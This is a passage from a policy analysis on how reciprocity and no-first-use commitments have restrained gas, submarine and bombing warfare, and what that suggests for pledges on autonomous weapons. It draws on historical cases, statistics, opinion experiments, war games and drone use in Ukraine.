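Britain assumed that the attack was intentional and tightened its defences, and German submariners cited the new measures when they asked for permission to attack freely. Germany had largely dropped the restrictions against Britain by October, and Britain dropped its own in the spring of 1940. The United States, which had protested against unrestricted submarine warfare for much of the First World War, ordered it against Japan within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor.

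Some German officers saw that they could pass off deliberate sinkings as mistakes. A naval staff paper of 22 September 1939 proposed "silent approval" for sinking darkened ships in areas where only British vessels operated. Captains would write in their logs that they had mistaken each victim for a warship. Karl Dönitz, who commanded the submarines, testified after the war that this never became an order, but his biographer Peter Padfield describes it as official policy. Either way, the paper shows a weakness in any rule that excuses honest mistakes, because often only the attacker knows what he thought he was attacking.

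### Why some accidents spread

Scharre and Lamberth blame accident, miscalculation and emotion for the collapse of restraint in bombing. But there were accidents with gas too, besides those at Bari and Anzio. Legro describes how Polish troops used mustard gas to defend a bridge at Jasło in September 1939, killing and injuring several German soldiers. The German army assumed that the Polish high command had not ordered it. General Franz Halder, the army's chief of staff, stopped the German foreign ministry from using the incident for propaganda.

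In the summer of 1941, German units in the Soviet Union sent back five reports of gas attacks, and twelve soldiers had mustard gas wounds. German headquarters decided that the Soviets had perhaps dropped a single gas bomb, and did nothing. Britain was also prepared to overlook the use of gas. When reports arrived in late 1940 that Italy was preparing to use it in Ethiopia, the War Office decided that Britain should not publicise it if it happened.

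Legro attributes the difference to military culture. He argues that a service that believes in a weapon prepares to use it and treats an enemy's accident as a deliberate attack, while a service that dislikes the weapon plays accidents down. German submarine crews had trained to attack merchant shipping, and Britain's air force had believed since the First World War that bombing could break an enemy's morale. The German air force was built mainly to support the army, which may be why it could ignore British bombs in May 1940. Neither country's army liked gas much, and many British officers resented the civilian chemists who came with it.

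The case of the British submarine Salmon contrasts with that of U-30. On 12 December 1939 Salmon sighted the German liner Bremen and surfaced to stop it, as the rules required, but a German aircraft drove the submarine away. The Bremen was carrying troops, so Salmon could lawfully have torpedoed it. The incident shows that a captain could follow the rules, but also that many would not want to, because surfacing exposed the submarine to attack and could let the target escape.

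Legro compares his theory with three others across seven episodes. One treats accidents as random, another treats the advantage of striking first as the cause, and the third predicts that all armed forces will favour escalation. His theory matches all seven outcomes, and none of the others matches more than three. This result is less impressive than it sounds because the episodes come from two countries in one war, and Legro decided what each theory predicted. In one of the seven, a British submarine sank another British submarine by mistake, so it is weak evidence about the rules on merchant ships.

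Historians also disagree about some of the evidence. Williamson Murray, whom Legro cites, argues that the German air force did take strategic bombing seriously. George Quester suggests that Churchill bombed Berlin to draw German attacks from Britain's fighter bases to London. Frederick Sallagar answers that the fighter force was not yet in serious trouble on 24 August, and Legro finds little direct evidence for Quester's theory.

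A simpler explanation is that each side broke the limit it had most to gain from breaking. Britain depended on imported food and materials, so submarines offered Germany a way to defeat it. After the fall of France, Britain had few means of attacking Germany except bombers. Germany was winning in May 1940 and hoped to make peace with Britain, so it had good reason to overlook a few raids.

Legro's best reply is that military beliefs do not simply follow from a country's circumstances. Between the wars, the Royal Navy expected to fight Japan, which depended heavily on sea trade, and Britain could not afford enough battleships for that war. The navy still did not seriously consider using cheaper submarines to cut off Japan's trade, which is good evidence that beliefs have some influence of their own.

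The simplicity of "no gas" must also have helped, as Schelling and, following him, Scharre and Lamberth argue. Simplicity does not explain everything, because Britain and Germany had the same vague understanding about bombing and reacted very differently to similar raids. But a simple rule reduces the number of incidents that governments have to react to. Bombers flew near cities night after night, and every crew made its own decisions in the dark. Governments could keep their gas in depots under central control, where junior officers could not decide to use it. So the clarity of the rule probably affected how often accidents happened, and military culture affected how governments responded to them.

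### Gas against weaker enemies

Since 1925, the main users of lethal gas in war have mostly used it against enemies that could not retaliate with gas. The table lists the best-known cases, along with the recent use of tear gas in Ukraine.

| War | Treaty position | Could the victim reply in kind? | Outside response | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy in Ethiopia, 1935–36 | Both in the Geneva Protocol | No | Limited sanctions over the invasion, nothing effective over gas | Italy conquered Ethiopia |
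| Japan in China, 1937–45 | China in the Protocol, Japan not | No | American warning in 1942, never carried out | Gas attacks went on for years |
| Egypt in Yemen, 1963–67 | Egypt in the Protocol, Yemen not | No | Very little | Egypt withdrew without winning |
| Iraq against Iran, 1983–88 | Both in the Protocol, Iraq with a reservation | Perhaps near the end | UN condemnation without penalties | Iraq used more gas, and Iran accepted a ceasefire |
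| Syrian civil war, 2012–18 | Syria in the Protocol, and in the Chemical Weapons Convention from 2013 | No | Disarmament deal, later air strikes | Attacks continued |
| Ukraine, since 2022 (tear gas) | Russia and Ukraine both in the convention | Probably, but not lawfully | Sanctions and joint protests | Reported use continues |

Italy's use of gas in Ethiopia was the clearest breach of the Protocol. Italian aircraft dropped mustard gas on soldiers and villagers, many of them barefoot. Carnegie Council's *The Rise and Fall (and Rise) of Chemical Weapons* (2018) cites a Soviet estimate that gas caused 15,000 of Ethiopia's 50,000 casualties.

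Italy claimed it was entitled to take reprisals for Ethiopian atrocities, including the killing of a captured Italian airman and the use of expanding bullets. But Mussolini had authorised the use of gas in October 1935, about two months before the airman died. The claim was also legally weak, because gassing villages across a country could hardly be a proportionate response to these acts.

Even a British-style reservation would not have released Italy, because Ethiopia had not used gas. The reservations were stricter than the general law of reprisals in that they let a state use gas only in reply to a breach of the Protocol's own rule. A conditional promise is therefore easier to defend against false excuses if only use of the same weapon can end it.

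The Carnegie Council reports that Japanese gas killed at least 2,000 Chinese people and injured 35,000. Britain's reaction shows how little protection a weaker ally could expect. In 1942, according to Legro, the British army preferred to ignore reports of the gas attacks because retaliation might lead Japan to use gas in India. In 1944, when India was no longer in danger, the British chiefs of staff still refused to accept the evidence.

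Egypt fought in Yemen's civil war for the new republic, against forces loyal to the deposed king. The Carnegie Council says Egypt used phosgene and mustard gas from 1963 and nerve gas by 1967. Some of the bombs had Cyrillic markings, which led analysts to suspect that the Soviet Union had supplied the nerve gas or was using Yemen as a testing ground. Yemen had not joined the Protocol, so Egypt's treaty promise did not cover Yemen.

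Comparing how the same country treated different enemies holds both the user and the weapon constant. Italy gassed Ethiopians in 1936 but did not gas the British army that drove it out of Ethiopia in 1941. Japan used gas regularly against China but not against the United States. Egypt had gas when it fought Israel in June 1967 and did not use it, though that war lasted only six days and Egypt may not have had the chance. Together, these cases make it hard to argue that the users simply had no objection to gas, and they seem to have cared a great deal about whom they were fighting.

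States had two reasons not to use gas against countries that could reply with it. They feared retaliation, and those countries usually also had masks and trained troops, so gas would have achieved less against them. Ethiopian villagers had neither protection nor a means of retaliating, so their case alone cannot show which mattered more. The difference is important for a planned commitment because, if gas is used mainly where it works best, protecting potential victims may do as much good as giving them weapons to retaliate with.

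In Syria, the attackers faced threats from outside powers, but not of retaliation in kind. President Obama had warned the Syrian government that using chemical weapons would cross a "red line". In August 2013 government forces killed more than 1,000 people with sarin, a nerve agent, in a suburb of Damascus. The United States threatened air strikes, and Russia then brokered a deal under which Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention and gave up its declared stocks. No threat had achieved as much in Ethiopia, China or Yemen.

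It did not end the attacks. A sarin attack in 2017 killed 83 people, and an attack on the town of Douma killed about 80 the next year. The United States bombed Syrian targets after each attack, joined by Britain and France the second time. Carnegie Council counted at least 50 chemical attacks by the government by 2018, many involving chlorine. The convention prohibits using any toxic chemical as a weapon, though Carnegie Council wrongly describes chlorine as outside the ban because of its many civilian uses. But a state may keep chlorine for uses such as treating water, so Syria could surrender its declared stocks and still have a means of attack.

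### When Iran could reply

The war between Iraq and Iran is the hardest test of the claim that states use gas only against enemies who cannot retaliate in kind. Iraq used mustard gas extensively from 1983 and later added nerve agents. Iran says that 60,000 of its soldiers needed treatment. Iran had no chemical weapons in the first years of the war, so Iraq's behaviour fits the claim.

It is uncertain when this changed. In December 1987 Iran's prime minister said that the country was making chemical weapons, and after the war Iran acknowledged having had a programme in the last phase of the fighting. If Iran could have retaliated in kind by early 1988, the threat had no visible effect. Iraq used more gas that year, including nerve agents in the offensives that recovered much of its lost territory. In March 1988 it attacked the Kurdish town of Halabja, inside Iraq, killing up to 5,000 people.

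Scharre and Lamberth state that both sides used chemical weapons extensively, but the evidence against Iran is much weaker than the evidence against Iraq. UN investigators found Iraqi soldiers with mustard gas injuries but could not establish whose gas had caused them, and on a crowded battlefield some of it may have been Iraq's own. Iran denies having used any. If it did use some, the war is even stronger evidence against the theory of deterrence, because actual retaliation would also have failed to stop Iraq.

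Iran's late chemical capability may have failed to restrain Iraq for several reasons. The simplest explanation is that Iran had some gas but could not do serious damage with it. Iraq had years of experience, better ways of delivering its weapons and an enemy whose troops often lacked protection, so it could expect to keep its advantage even if both sides used gas. By 1988 Iraq had also been using gas for five years, so the two sides had no existing rule against gas to preserve and would have had to create one in the middle of a desperate war.

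The outside world gave Iraq little reason to stop. The UN Security Council had condemned Iraq's use of gas by 1986 but imposed no penalty. The United States, which was hostile to Iran, muted its criticism of Iraq, and American officials suggested that Iran might have carried out the attack on Halabja. In July 1988 Iraq's foreign minister, Tariq Aziz, finally admitted that Iraq had used gas, but said that Iran had used it first. Like Italy in Ethiopia, Iraq tried to present its own first use as retaliation, which its reservation to the Protocol allowed.

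Three years later, in the Gulf War of 1991, Iraq still had chemical weapons but did not use them against the American-led coalition. The United States had warned that Iraq would pay "a terrible price" if it used them. The warning did not specify a chemical reply, and the United States had many other ways to carry it out. The threat may not have been decisive, because coalition troops also had good protection and bombing had disrupted the Iraqi army. Still, the contrast with Iran suggests that Iraq responded more to the likely severity of retaliation than to whether it would involve gas.

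The claim about weaker enemies is therefore a good rough description of how states have used lethal gas since 1925, but not a law. Polish troops used mustard gas in 1939 against Germany, which could easily have retaliated in kind, and in the First World War both sides kept using gas for years after both had it. A list of gas attacks also doesn't show how often states refrained from using gas on enemies who could not have retaliated with it. Finding that out would require looking at all wars, including the many without gas attacks.

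### Tear gas and the edge of the rule

Irritants such as tear gas rarely kill by themselves, and police forces use them against their own citizens. This made it easy for governments to argue that the Protocol's ban on gas did not cover them. The United States made this argument during the Vietnam War, in which it began using the irritant CS in 1965. Officials first defended CS as a humane way to deal with fighters hiding among civilians. American troops went on to use it in a way that made other weapons more deadly, driving enemy soldiers out of bunkers and tunnels into the open, where artillery and gunfire could kill them.

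Lethal gas has followed irritants in several wars. In the First World War tear gas came before chlorine. Japan used irritants in China before it used mustard gas, and Iraq reportedly fired tear gas at Iranian troops in 1982, the year before its large-scale use of mustard gas. American forces, however, used irritants in Vietnam and did not go on to use lethal gas. The other governments might have used lethal gas anyway, so the sequence alone does not show that irritants led to it. Still, an army that has fired irritants already has shells, trained crews and some idea of how the enemy and the rest of the world will react.

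During the Vietnam War, governments disagreed about whether international law allowed the use of riot control agents in combat. The Chemical Weapons Convention settles the question by allowing its members to use these agents for policing but not "as a method of warfare". The war in Ukraine is a test of whether a large army will obey this rule when it has reasons to break it.

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the convention, has confirmed CS on the Ukrainian front several times. Its first report, OPCW (2024), found the agent in a grenade and in soil from a trench. OPCW (2025) summarises the findings from February 2025, which confirmed CS in connection with three more incidents from October 2024. A third report, that June, concerned an incident near the village of Mariivka. According to The Sun Malaysia's *Chemical weapons watchdog again finds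 banned tear gas in Ukraine samples*, seven samples contained the agent, including the remains of a drone. None of the three reports identified who had used it.

In November 2026 Ukraine circulated its own investigation of a September 2024 attack, conducted with OPCW help. Meduza's *Ukrainian investigation finds Russia used tear gas against Ukrainian troops, AP reports* (2026) calls it the first investigation to link the use of CS tear gas to the Russian military. The evidence includes a video from a pro-Russian Telegram channel of a tear gas grenade falling on Ukrainian troops. Russia's envoy called the post a fabrication (Vivdych, 2026, *Ukraine's own probe blames Russian troops for a 2024 tear-gas attack*). Russia denies using banned agents and accuses Ukraine of doing so. In July 2026 Russia said it had given the OPCW evidence of smoke grenades containing chloropicrin, a First World War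 choking agent, at Ukrainian positions (Rossiyskaya Gazeta, 2026). The United States had accused Russia of using the same agent in 2024.

The use of gas is better established than its scale. Ukraine says it has documented more than 14,000 cases since 2022, and that about 3,000 of them left soldiers needing medical care. It had earlier reported almost 11,000 cases to the OPCW, with 2,862 soldiers seeking treatment. Nobody outside Ukraine has checked most of these cases. Even if the true number were a tenth as large, tear gas would be a routine weapon on this front.

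The military purpose seems to be the same as in Vietnam. Dunya News' *Dozens of countries call on Russia to halt alleged use* (2026), a Reuters report, cites Western intelligence findings that Russian forces use the gas to drive Ukrainian soldiers out of their trenches and then fire on them. On 25 November officials from 34 countries and the European Union called for an immediate end to the use of toxic chemicals and riot control agents in the war. The United States had earlier imposed sanctions in response, and in 2025 the Netherlands and Germany reported that Russia's use of banned chemicals was increasing.

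Ukraine could probably reply with tear gas, since CS is widely available. Russia's alleged use of it therefore doesn't fit the pattern of gas being used against those who can't retaliate in kind. More likely, retaliation with an irritant is not frightening enough to deter, while retaliation with lethal gas would be illegal, far out of proportion and likely to lose Ukraine the support of its allies. Each grenade is too small a violation to justify a major response, so thousands can be used without any single grenade prompting one.

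Irritants also make false alarms more likely. A soldier choking on gas cannot tell at once whether it is CS or something worse, and Ukraine has reported cases of acute poisoning by a substance it could not identify. The convention forbids any chemical reply, so a state attacked with tear gas can no longer lawfully respond with mustard gas, as Britain's reservation might have allowed. But the convention does not replace the threat of chemical retaliation with a comparable deterrent.

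Neither side is known to have used nerve agents or mustard gas on the battlefield in Ukraine. The two armies may have settled on a new limit that allows irritants but not lethal gas. That would be better than no limit, but much closer to Schelling's "some gas" than to "no gas". The accusations about chloropicrin show how quickly people start to disagree about where such a limit is.

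## Statistics, opinion experiments and war games

The political scientist James Morrow and a team of assistants rated how each side treated its enemies in wars between states, with and without gas attacks, from the Boxer Rebellion to the Gulf War of 1991. Morrow (2007), in *When Do States Follow the Laws of War?*, used the ratings to argue that states obey the laws of war largely because each side enforces them on the other. The 2014 book *Order within Anarchy* develops the argument, and an early draft of the book, Morrow's *The Laws of War as an International Institution* (2009), gives the numbers in detail.

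The team split each war into pairs of enemies that fought each other. For each pair, they judged how each side treated the other on nine issues, including bombing, war at sea, prisoners, civilians, and chemical and biological weapons. They scored how serious the violations were and how often they happened, then combined the scores into four levels, from full compliance to complete disregard. Of the 947 ratings that Morrow treats as based on evidence, 41 percent are full compliance and 6 percent are complete disregard.

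Morrow tested reciprocity by comparing the two sides' ratings for the whole war. In more than half of the cases both sides were at the same level, and in over 90 percent they were no more than one level apart. The best test would use a dated record of every violation and reply, but no such record exists, partly because people who commit atrocities hide them.

A shared treaty seems to make enemies match each other's conduct more closely, whether good or bad. After adjusting for the issue, the type of government, the balance of power and the intensity of the war, Morrow found that each side's conduct followed the other's between 28 and 162 percent more strongly when both had ratified the latest treaty on the issue. Full compliance was also slightly more likely. Before these adjustments, states complied fully in 42 percent of cases when both sides had ratified and in 39 percent of the rest.

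Morrow also found that non-democracies that had attached a reservation to a treaty committed slightly more violations than those that had not, but found no significant difference among democracies. This is weak evidence about the Geneva Protocol, because the data combine reservations of every kind and few concern retaliation.

Restraint usually failed early. The daily risk of a first violation fell by more than half in the first month of a war. After one side's first violation, the other had almost a five-in-six chance of committing its own within five days. The second violation may have been swift retaliation, but the two may also have been unrelated, because the first big battle gives both armies their first prisoners.

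In theory, the threat of retaliation weakens as a war nears its end. Morrow found only nine cases in which serious violations on an issue began after a year or more of fighting. The violator was clearly losing in only one of them, when Serbia marched Austro-Hungarian prisoners across the Albanian mountains in 1915. The data give little support to the idea that losing states abandon restraint at the last moment. But the weakest limits had usually collapsed long before then, so the ones that survived may have been unusually strong.

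States also seem to have retaliated mostly in kind. When one side treated civilians worse than Morrow's model predicted, the other did not regularly respond by mistreating prisoners. Of 28 such links between different issues, only one was significant at the 5 percent level, about what would be expected by chance.

### How gas compares with other issues

Chemical and biological weapons have the best record of the issues Morrow compared. The table shows five of these issues. The gap is the average difference in compliance between the two sides, so zero would mean that enemies always complied equally well or badly.

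| Issue | Pairs of enemies | At least one side violated | Both sides violated | Average gap, all pairs | Average gap, pairs with a violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | 102 | 23 | 9 | 0.24 | 1.04 |
| Bombing | 80 | 60 | 27 | 0.61 | 0.82 |
| War at sea | 50 | 38 | 16 | 0.72 | 0.95 |
| Prisoners of war | 85 | 79 | 62 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| Civilians | 90 | 88 | 79 | 0.69 | 0.70 |

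Enemies matched each other more closely on chemical and biological weapons than on any other issue, because in 79 of the 102 pairs neither side used them. In the other 23 pairs, at least one side did, and the gap between enemies was the widest of any issue because in 14 of those pairs only one side used them. The apparent reciprocity therefore comes almost entirely from mutual non-use, which could have many causes besides reciprocity.

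Morrow's coding makes this worse, because he recorded full compliance whenever specialist histories did not mention any use of chemical weapons, and he assumed that every state could have made them if it had wanted to. Two countries that had no gas and never considered getting it therefore count as a perfect case of mutual restraint.

Morrow attributes the ranking to differences in how much harm soldiers can do on their own initiative. Any soldier can shoot a prisoner, but commanders control the use of gas. Unauthorised violations make it hard to tell whether the enemy's government still means to keep the rules. The effect is large, with expected compliance about one full level lower for the treatment of civilians than for chemical weapons.

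On this account, a commitment on autonomous targeting would depend on who controls the software. It will face some of the same problems as the rules on prisoners if a drone's operator can switch off human approval in the field, but will be more like the ban on gas if only a central command can do so.

### Why similar conduct may not be reciprocity

Two armies can behave alike because the same thing is affecting both. A long and bloody war, for example, may make each side crueller whatever the other does. Morrow adjusted for the number of battle deaths. He also tried to account for each side's influence on the other by replacing the enemy's actual conduct with a prediction based on other factors. This works only if those factors affect the first side's conduct solely through their effect on the enemy's, which is hard to guarantee in a war. Morrow concedes that when both sides comply, the data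 cannot separate fear of retaliation from self-restraint.

States tend to join treaties they expect to keep, so ratification isn't random either. Wallace found in *Regulating Conflict* that past experience of war helps explain which states committed to the 1949 Geneva Conventions and the 1977 protocols. The same experience could easily affect how they fight.

The apparent advantage of ratifying a treaty in one of Morrow's raw comparisons disappears when bombing is excluded. The comparison covers the issues on which officers rather than ordinary soldiers control violations, namely gas, bombing, war at sea and ceasefires. Both sides complied fully in 57 percent of pairs when both had ratified the relevant treaty, but in only 37 percent when neither had. However, 80 of the 119 pairs in the second group concern bombing, for which no treaty was ever in force. Without them, the second figure rises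 to 62 percent (24 of 39 pairs). This does not refute Morrow's main analysis, which adjusts for differences between issues, but it shows how much depends on that adjustment.

In the Second World War, about 4 percent of Germany's Western prisoners of war died, compared with 57 percent of its Soviet prisoners. In *Gaming the Laws of War*, a review of Morrow's book, Chilton calls this the clearest illustration of the book's argument, because the Western powers had ratified the relevant treaties and the Soviet Union had not. But the Nazi leadership also regarded the war in the east as a racial war of annihilation, so Soviet ratification probably would not have saved most of those prisoners.

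Chilton doubts that the results will carry over to future wars. Nearly every state has now joined the Geneva Conventions, so membership is little evidence of what a government intends, and most wars are now fought within states. Joining a new pledge on autonomous weapons would be better evidence of intent, because governments could still refuse. Chilton adds that pressing reluctant states to join a treaty makes joining weaker evidence, which is a good reason not to judge a pledge by its number of signatures.

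### Catalogues of weapons bans

Legal scholars have instead listed past attempts to restrict weapons and looked for what the successful ones had in common. Scharre and Lamberth summarise two of these lists and add their own.

Sean Watts identifies six features of a weapon that affect whether states will accept limits on it: its effectiveness, novelty and notoriety, how widely armies have deployed it, whether military doctors can treat the wounds, and how far it threatens the existing order. Rebecca Crootof studies outright bans and names eight factors. Some concern the weapon, such as whether it causes unnecessary suffering, strikes indiscriminately or does something no other weapon can. Others concern the ban, including how clearly it is written, whether it builds on an earlier treaty, and which states join.

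Both put military effectiveness at or near the top. In Scharre and Lamberth's summary, neither includes fear of reprisal as a separate factor. Scharre and Lamberth themselves consider it central, arguing that in the heat of war it restrains armies more than international disapproval does. One of their examples is the German sawback bayonet of the First World War, which had a serrated edge for cutting wood. Germany withdrew it after reports that British and French troops were torturing and killing soldiers caught with one. The threat worked, but it fell on the individual soldiers who carried the weapon and was not retaliation in kind.

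Scharre and Lamberth also conclude that an agreement's legal status has little or no bearing on its success, meaning whether restraint held. This can be reconciled with Morrow's stronger result, which is about how closely enemies matched each other. A treaty could clarify for both sides what to reciprocate without making either more willing to hold back.

Such catalogues mostly contain weapons that somebody tried to restrict, so they can't show how often states made no attempt to restrict equally horrible weapons. They share many cases, and Scharre and Lamberth built on the other two, so their agreement doesn't amount to three independent findings. The reasoning can also become circular if researchers judge a weapon's usefulness by how militaries ended up using it, because they will then find that useful weapons are hard to control. Submarines and bombers proved their value after the limits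 on them failed, while gas had little chance to prove its value in the Second World War.

### What the public would accept

Survey experiments avoid the problem of shared causes. Researchers randomly assign people different versions of the same question, so any reliable difference in their answers must come from the wording. But these experiments measure opinions rather than what governments do.

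A 2013 survey by the political scientist Charli Carpenter found that about 55 percent of Americans opposed autonomous weapons. *Public opinion and the politics of the killer robots debate* (Horowitz, 2016) reported an experiment in which opposition weakened substantially when the weapons offered greater military benefits than the alternatives. Horowitz later told a student newspaper that people's moral qualms "go away" if adversaries are already developing and deploying the weapons (*Public Attitude Toward Autonomous Weapons Systems*, The Colgate Maroon-News). Carpenter objected that the experiment had only tried conditions favourable to the weapons (*How Not to Measure the Public Conscience*, Duck of Minerva, 2016). That is a fair criticism of any estimate of overall support, but it matters less for the narrower finding that rivalry makes people more permissive.

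A Gallup poll of 3,128 Americans in spring 2025 points the same way. Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025) reports that 39 percent favoured the United States developing AI-enabled weapons and 48 percent opposed it. Support rose to 53 percent if another country was building them. But AI-enabled weapons are a much wider category than autonomous ones. The question was also about building the weapons, whereas a no-first-use commitment depends on whether people would insist on waiting until the enemy had used them.

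*Algorithmic Aversion?* (Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka, 2023) reports the most detailed experiment on the use of autonomous weapons. The researchers asked 999 Americans to imagine a UN-backed operation against insurgents in Nigeria. The commander could attack a suspected training camp with a drone flown by a human pilot or with one that chose its own targets. When given no information about errors, only 7 percent preferred the autonomous drone.

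Other participants read that both drones were equally likely to mistake civilians for insurgents. This doubled the odds (the number who chose the autonomous drone divided by the number who didn't). When the autonomous drone was modestly more accurate, the odds were ten times higher again. These ratios imply that support rose from 7 percent to about 13 percent and then to roughly 60 percent. Making the autonomous drone much more accurate added little, so a sizeable minority still wanted a human pilot. Telling people that officers would be held accountable for unlawful deaths had no significant effect.

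Many people evidently assume that autonomous weapons make more mistakes. In a separate sample of 300 Americans, the average estimate of the risk of hitting the wrong target was 55 percent for the autonomous drone and 37 percent for the other drone. So for most participants, the opposition was not a taboo. If it rests largely on a belief about accuracy, a manufacturer could weaken it with good test results.

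This does not seem to be limited to Americans or to wars against insurgents. *Mind over Metal*, by Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues, reports a similar experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. Information about targeting errors had similar effects in all four countries, according to a summary by the Peace Research Center Prague. Whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state made no significant difference. Support was highest in China.

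For *Beyond Killer Robots*, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries, including China and the United States, about six military uses of AI. A system that finds and destroys enemy units without human intervention was the least popular use in every country. People who saw greater risks in AI were more supportive of its military use. This was a survey rather than an experiment, so it cannot show what caused the answers, but the researchers suggest that some of these people may regard military AI as a strategic necessity. If so, warnings about the dangers of autonomous weapons could increase support for having them.

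### Comparing autonomous weapons with gas and nuclear weapons

In *Too brutal for war*, Allison, Herzog and Sukin (2026) tested whether people object to certain weapons themselves or only to their effects. In January 2023, 1,046 Americans each compared ten pairs of possible strikes on a Chinese or Russian weapons factory. The researchers randomly varied the type of weapon, the chance of success (65 or 95 percent) and whether the strike would kill "some", "many" or "a massive amount" of people.

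The number of deaths mattered most. But when deaths and the chance of success were equal, people preferred cyber attacks, followed by conventional weapons, cluster munitions, chemical weapons, biological weapons and finally nuclear weapons. Approval of chemical strikes was more than half a standard deviation below approval of conventional ones, a moderate to large difference. The difference between chemical and nuclear strikes was only 0.14 standard deviations. An earlier experiment by Smetana and others found that people disliked chemical weapons more than nuclear ones, so the exact ranking probably depends on the scenario.

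Even when a nuclear strike was likely to succeed and a non-nuclear one had only moderate odds, 76 percent chose the non-nuclear strike. In the drone experiment, a modest advantage in accuracy changed most people's preference. The two results are not strictly comparable, because one advantage was military success and the other was fewer mistakes that might kill civilians. Still, they suggest that autonomous weapons do not yet carry the kind of stigma that gas and nuclear weapons have acquired. A conditional commitment on autonomous weapons would therefore get less help from public revulsion than the Geneva Protocol did.

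Nobody in the imagined war had yet used chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, so the experiment measures approval of first use, not of retaliation. Chilton's experiment in *The Laws of War and Public Opinion* comes closer to testing reciprocity, and it gave qualified support to the idea that democracies keep the laws of war when they expect the enemy to do the same.

Answering these questions is very different from making a decision as a government at war. The participants had no relatives at the front and faced no retaliation. Real wars can also change opinion quickly, as American views on using gas against Japan did between 1943 and 1945. But Allison and colleagues cite experiments in which senior politicians changed their views after seeing polls, and in which public resistance made officers more reluctant to recommend force. Public opinion may therefore influence how easily a government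 can defend a first use, even if it does not determine the decision.

### War games

In a war game, players act as governments or commanders and respond to each other's moves, which survey respondents cannot do. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (Wong and colleagues, 2020) describes the best-known game on autonomous forces, from the American research organisation RAND. The players faced a fictional future crisis in East Asia, in which the opposing forces had many autonomous systems and could decide how much freedom to give them.

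Some players changed these settings to signal their resolve. The speed of the autonomous systems also led to unintended escalation. Both results are problems for a no-first-use commitment. If handing control to the machines is a useful threat, governments will want to do it early in a crisis, before anyone has fired. If the machines then attack sooner than their owners expected, the other side may mistake this for deliberate first use.

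The game can help identify a way in which restraint could fail, but it cannot show how likely that failure is. Nobody played the same crisis many times with and without autonomous weapons, so other features of the scenario or the choices of a few players could have produced the escalation. Players also know that nobody will die, which may make them bolder than real leaders.

Researchers could run more war games by having AI models play instead of people. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth et al., 2024) compared the choices of 214 national security experts with those of language models simulating teams of experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The choices were broadly similar but differed on particular actions, and the models could be more aggressive. Newer models may imitate experts better, but even thousands of simulated games would show how governments behave only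 if the experts themselves play as real leaders would act.

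## Autonomous weapons in use, and whether a first use can be recognised

Armed forces have used simple autonomous weapons for more than 80 years. In 1943 the United States began attacking German submarines with the Mark 24 Fido, a torpedo that steered towards sounds its microphones picked up. Fleming (2025), in *Why we should limit the autonomy of AI-enabled weapons*, counts it as an early example of a weapon that identifies and attacks targets automatically. A promise not to be the first to use any autonomous weapon therefore could not prevent first use, which happened about eight decades ago.

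States can pledge not to use a weapon first even if it has been used in the past. Armies had fired millions of gas shells before 1925, and the Geneva Protocol applied to each state from the day it joined. But most people in 1925 knew what a gas attack was. With autonomous weapons, governments would first have to agree which uses count as ordinary and which as new, and then be able to recognise a new use when it happened.

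### The accepted systems

According to Scharre (2024) in *The Perilous Coming Age of AI Warfare*, at least 30 countries operate defences with autonomous modes. Some of these systems shoot down missiles and aircraft, and others protect tanks from rockets, all under human supervision.

Because these defences are used within narrow limits, few governments object to them. They fire at objects that are always military, such as missiles. The ICRC reports that many autonomous weapons are fixed in place, and that armed forces mostly use them where there are no civilians, or put up barriers to keep civilians out. Their use is also brief, since an interception takes seconds and a homing torpedo stops when its battery runs down. Aircrews usually dropped the Fido where they had just seen a submarine dive, so a person had in effect already picked the target.

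Loitering munitions, which circle over an area until a target appears, loosen these limits. Israel's Harpy, for example, attacks air defence radars. Its range of targets is narrow, because a radar gives off a distinctive signal and is nearly always military, but it searches a wide area of enemy territory. GIGA (2026), a paper from a German research institute, classifies the Harpy as a weapon with the human "out of the loop".

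The same paper classifies Iran's Shahed-136 as having a human "in the loop", but the basic Shahed flies to coordinates that somebody entered before launch, and nobody monitors it on the way. Such labels are therefore a poor guide to what the human does. It would be better to base a pledge on who chose the target than on whether anybody was in a loop.

Governments would also have to agree on when use begins. The ICRC argues that each strike by an autonomous weapon is an attack that starts when a person activates the weapon, but it acknowledges that others disagree. If an army launches a munition that circles over enemy territory for two hours looking for radar, finds none and crashes, there seems to have been no attack on the ICRC's account, because the munition struck nothing. The enemy might still reasonably regard the launch itself as a first use.

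### Why jamming favours autonomy

The pilot of a typical small drone in Ukraine steers by live video, and both the video and the pilot's commands travel by radio. A jammer drowns out these signals with noise. The link is most likely to fail just before impact, when the drone is close to the jammer and so low that hills or buildings may block the signal. The enemy can also trace the signals to the pilot. Scharre considers attacking pilots a sound strategy, since a remotely controlled drone is useless without its pilot.

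The simplest remedy is to automate only the last part of the flight. The pilot finds a target and marks it on the screen, and software then steers the drone into it even if the link fails. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study by an American research institute based on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian military officials and manufacturers, estimates that this kind of autonomous navigation raises the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent, so one or two drones can often do what would otherwise take eight or nine.

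Even if two guided drones replace only eight plain ones, the least favourable of these figures, a guided drone could cost four times as much without raising the cost per target. Guided drones also reduce training time, because a soldier can learn to use the autonomous features in half an hour to a day. In combat the software can recognise and lock on to a target from about 1 kilometre away on average, up from 300 metres.

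These estimates come from people who build or use the drones, not from a controlled trial, and Ukrainian forces count a strike within a "reasonable radius" as good enough. Some of the gain probably comes from replacing inexperienced pilots rather than from defeating jammers. Even if the improvement were half as large, an army in a long war would still not want to give it up.

An army can get nearly all of this benefit without fully autonomous targeting, by having a pilot pick the target. Letting software pick it helps mainly when the link fails before a pilot could see the target, as in attacks far behind the front, or when one person has too many drones to watch. CSIS does not measure this additional benefit, which matters most for a pledge because it is what a government would gain by breaking one.

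Both armies also defeat jamming with drones that trail a thin optical fibre. The fibre carries the video and commands, but it limits the drone's range and can snag. McAuliffe (2026), in *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones*, worries that battlefield incentives will "completely push aside human targeting". This seems more likely for long-range attacks, where a fibre is no help, than at the front, where a pilot can usually mark the target in time.

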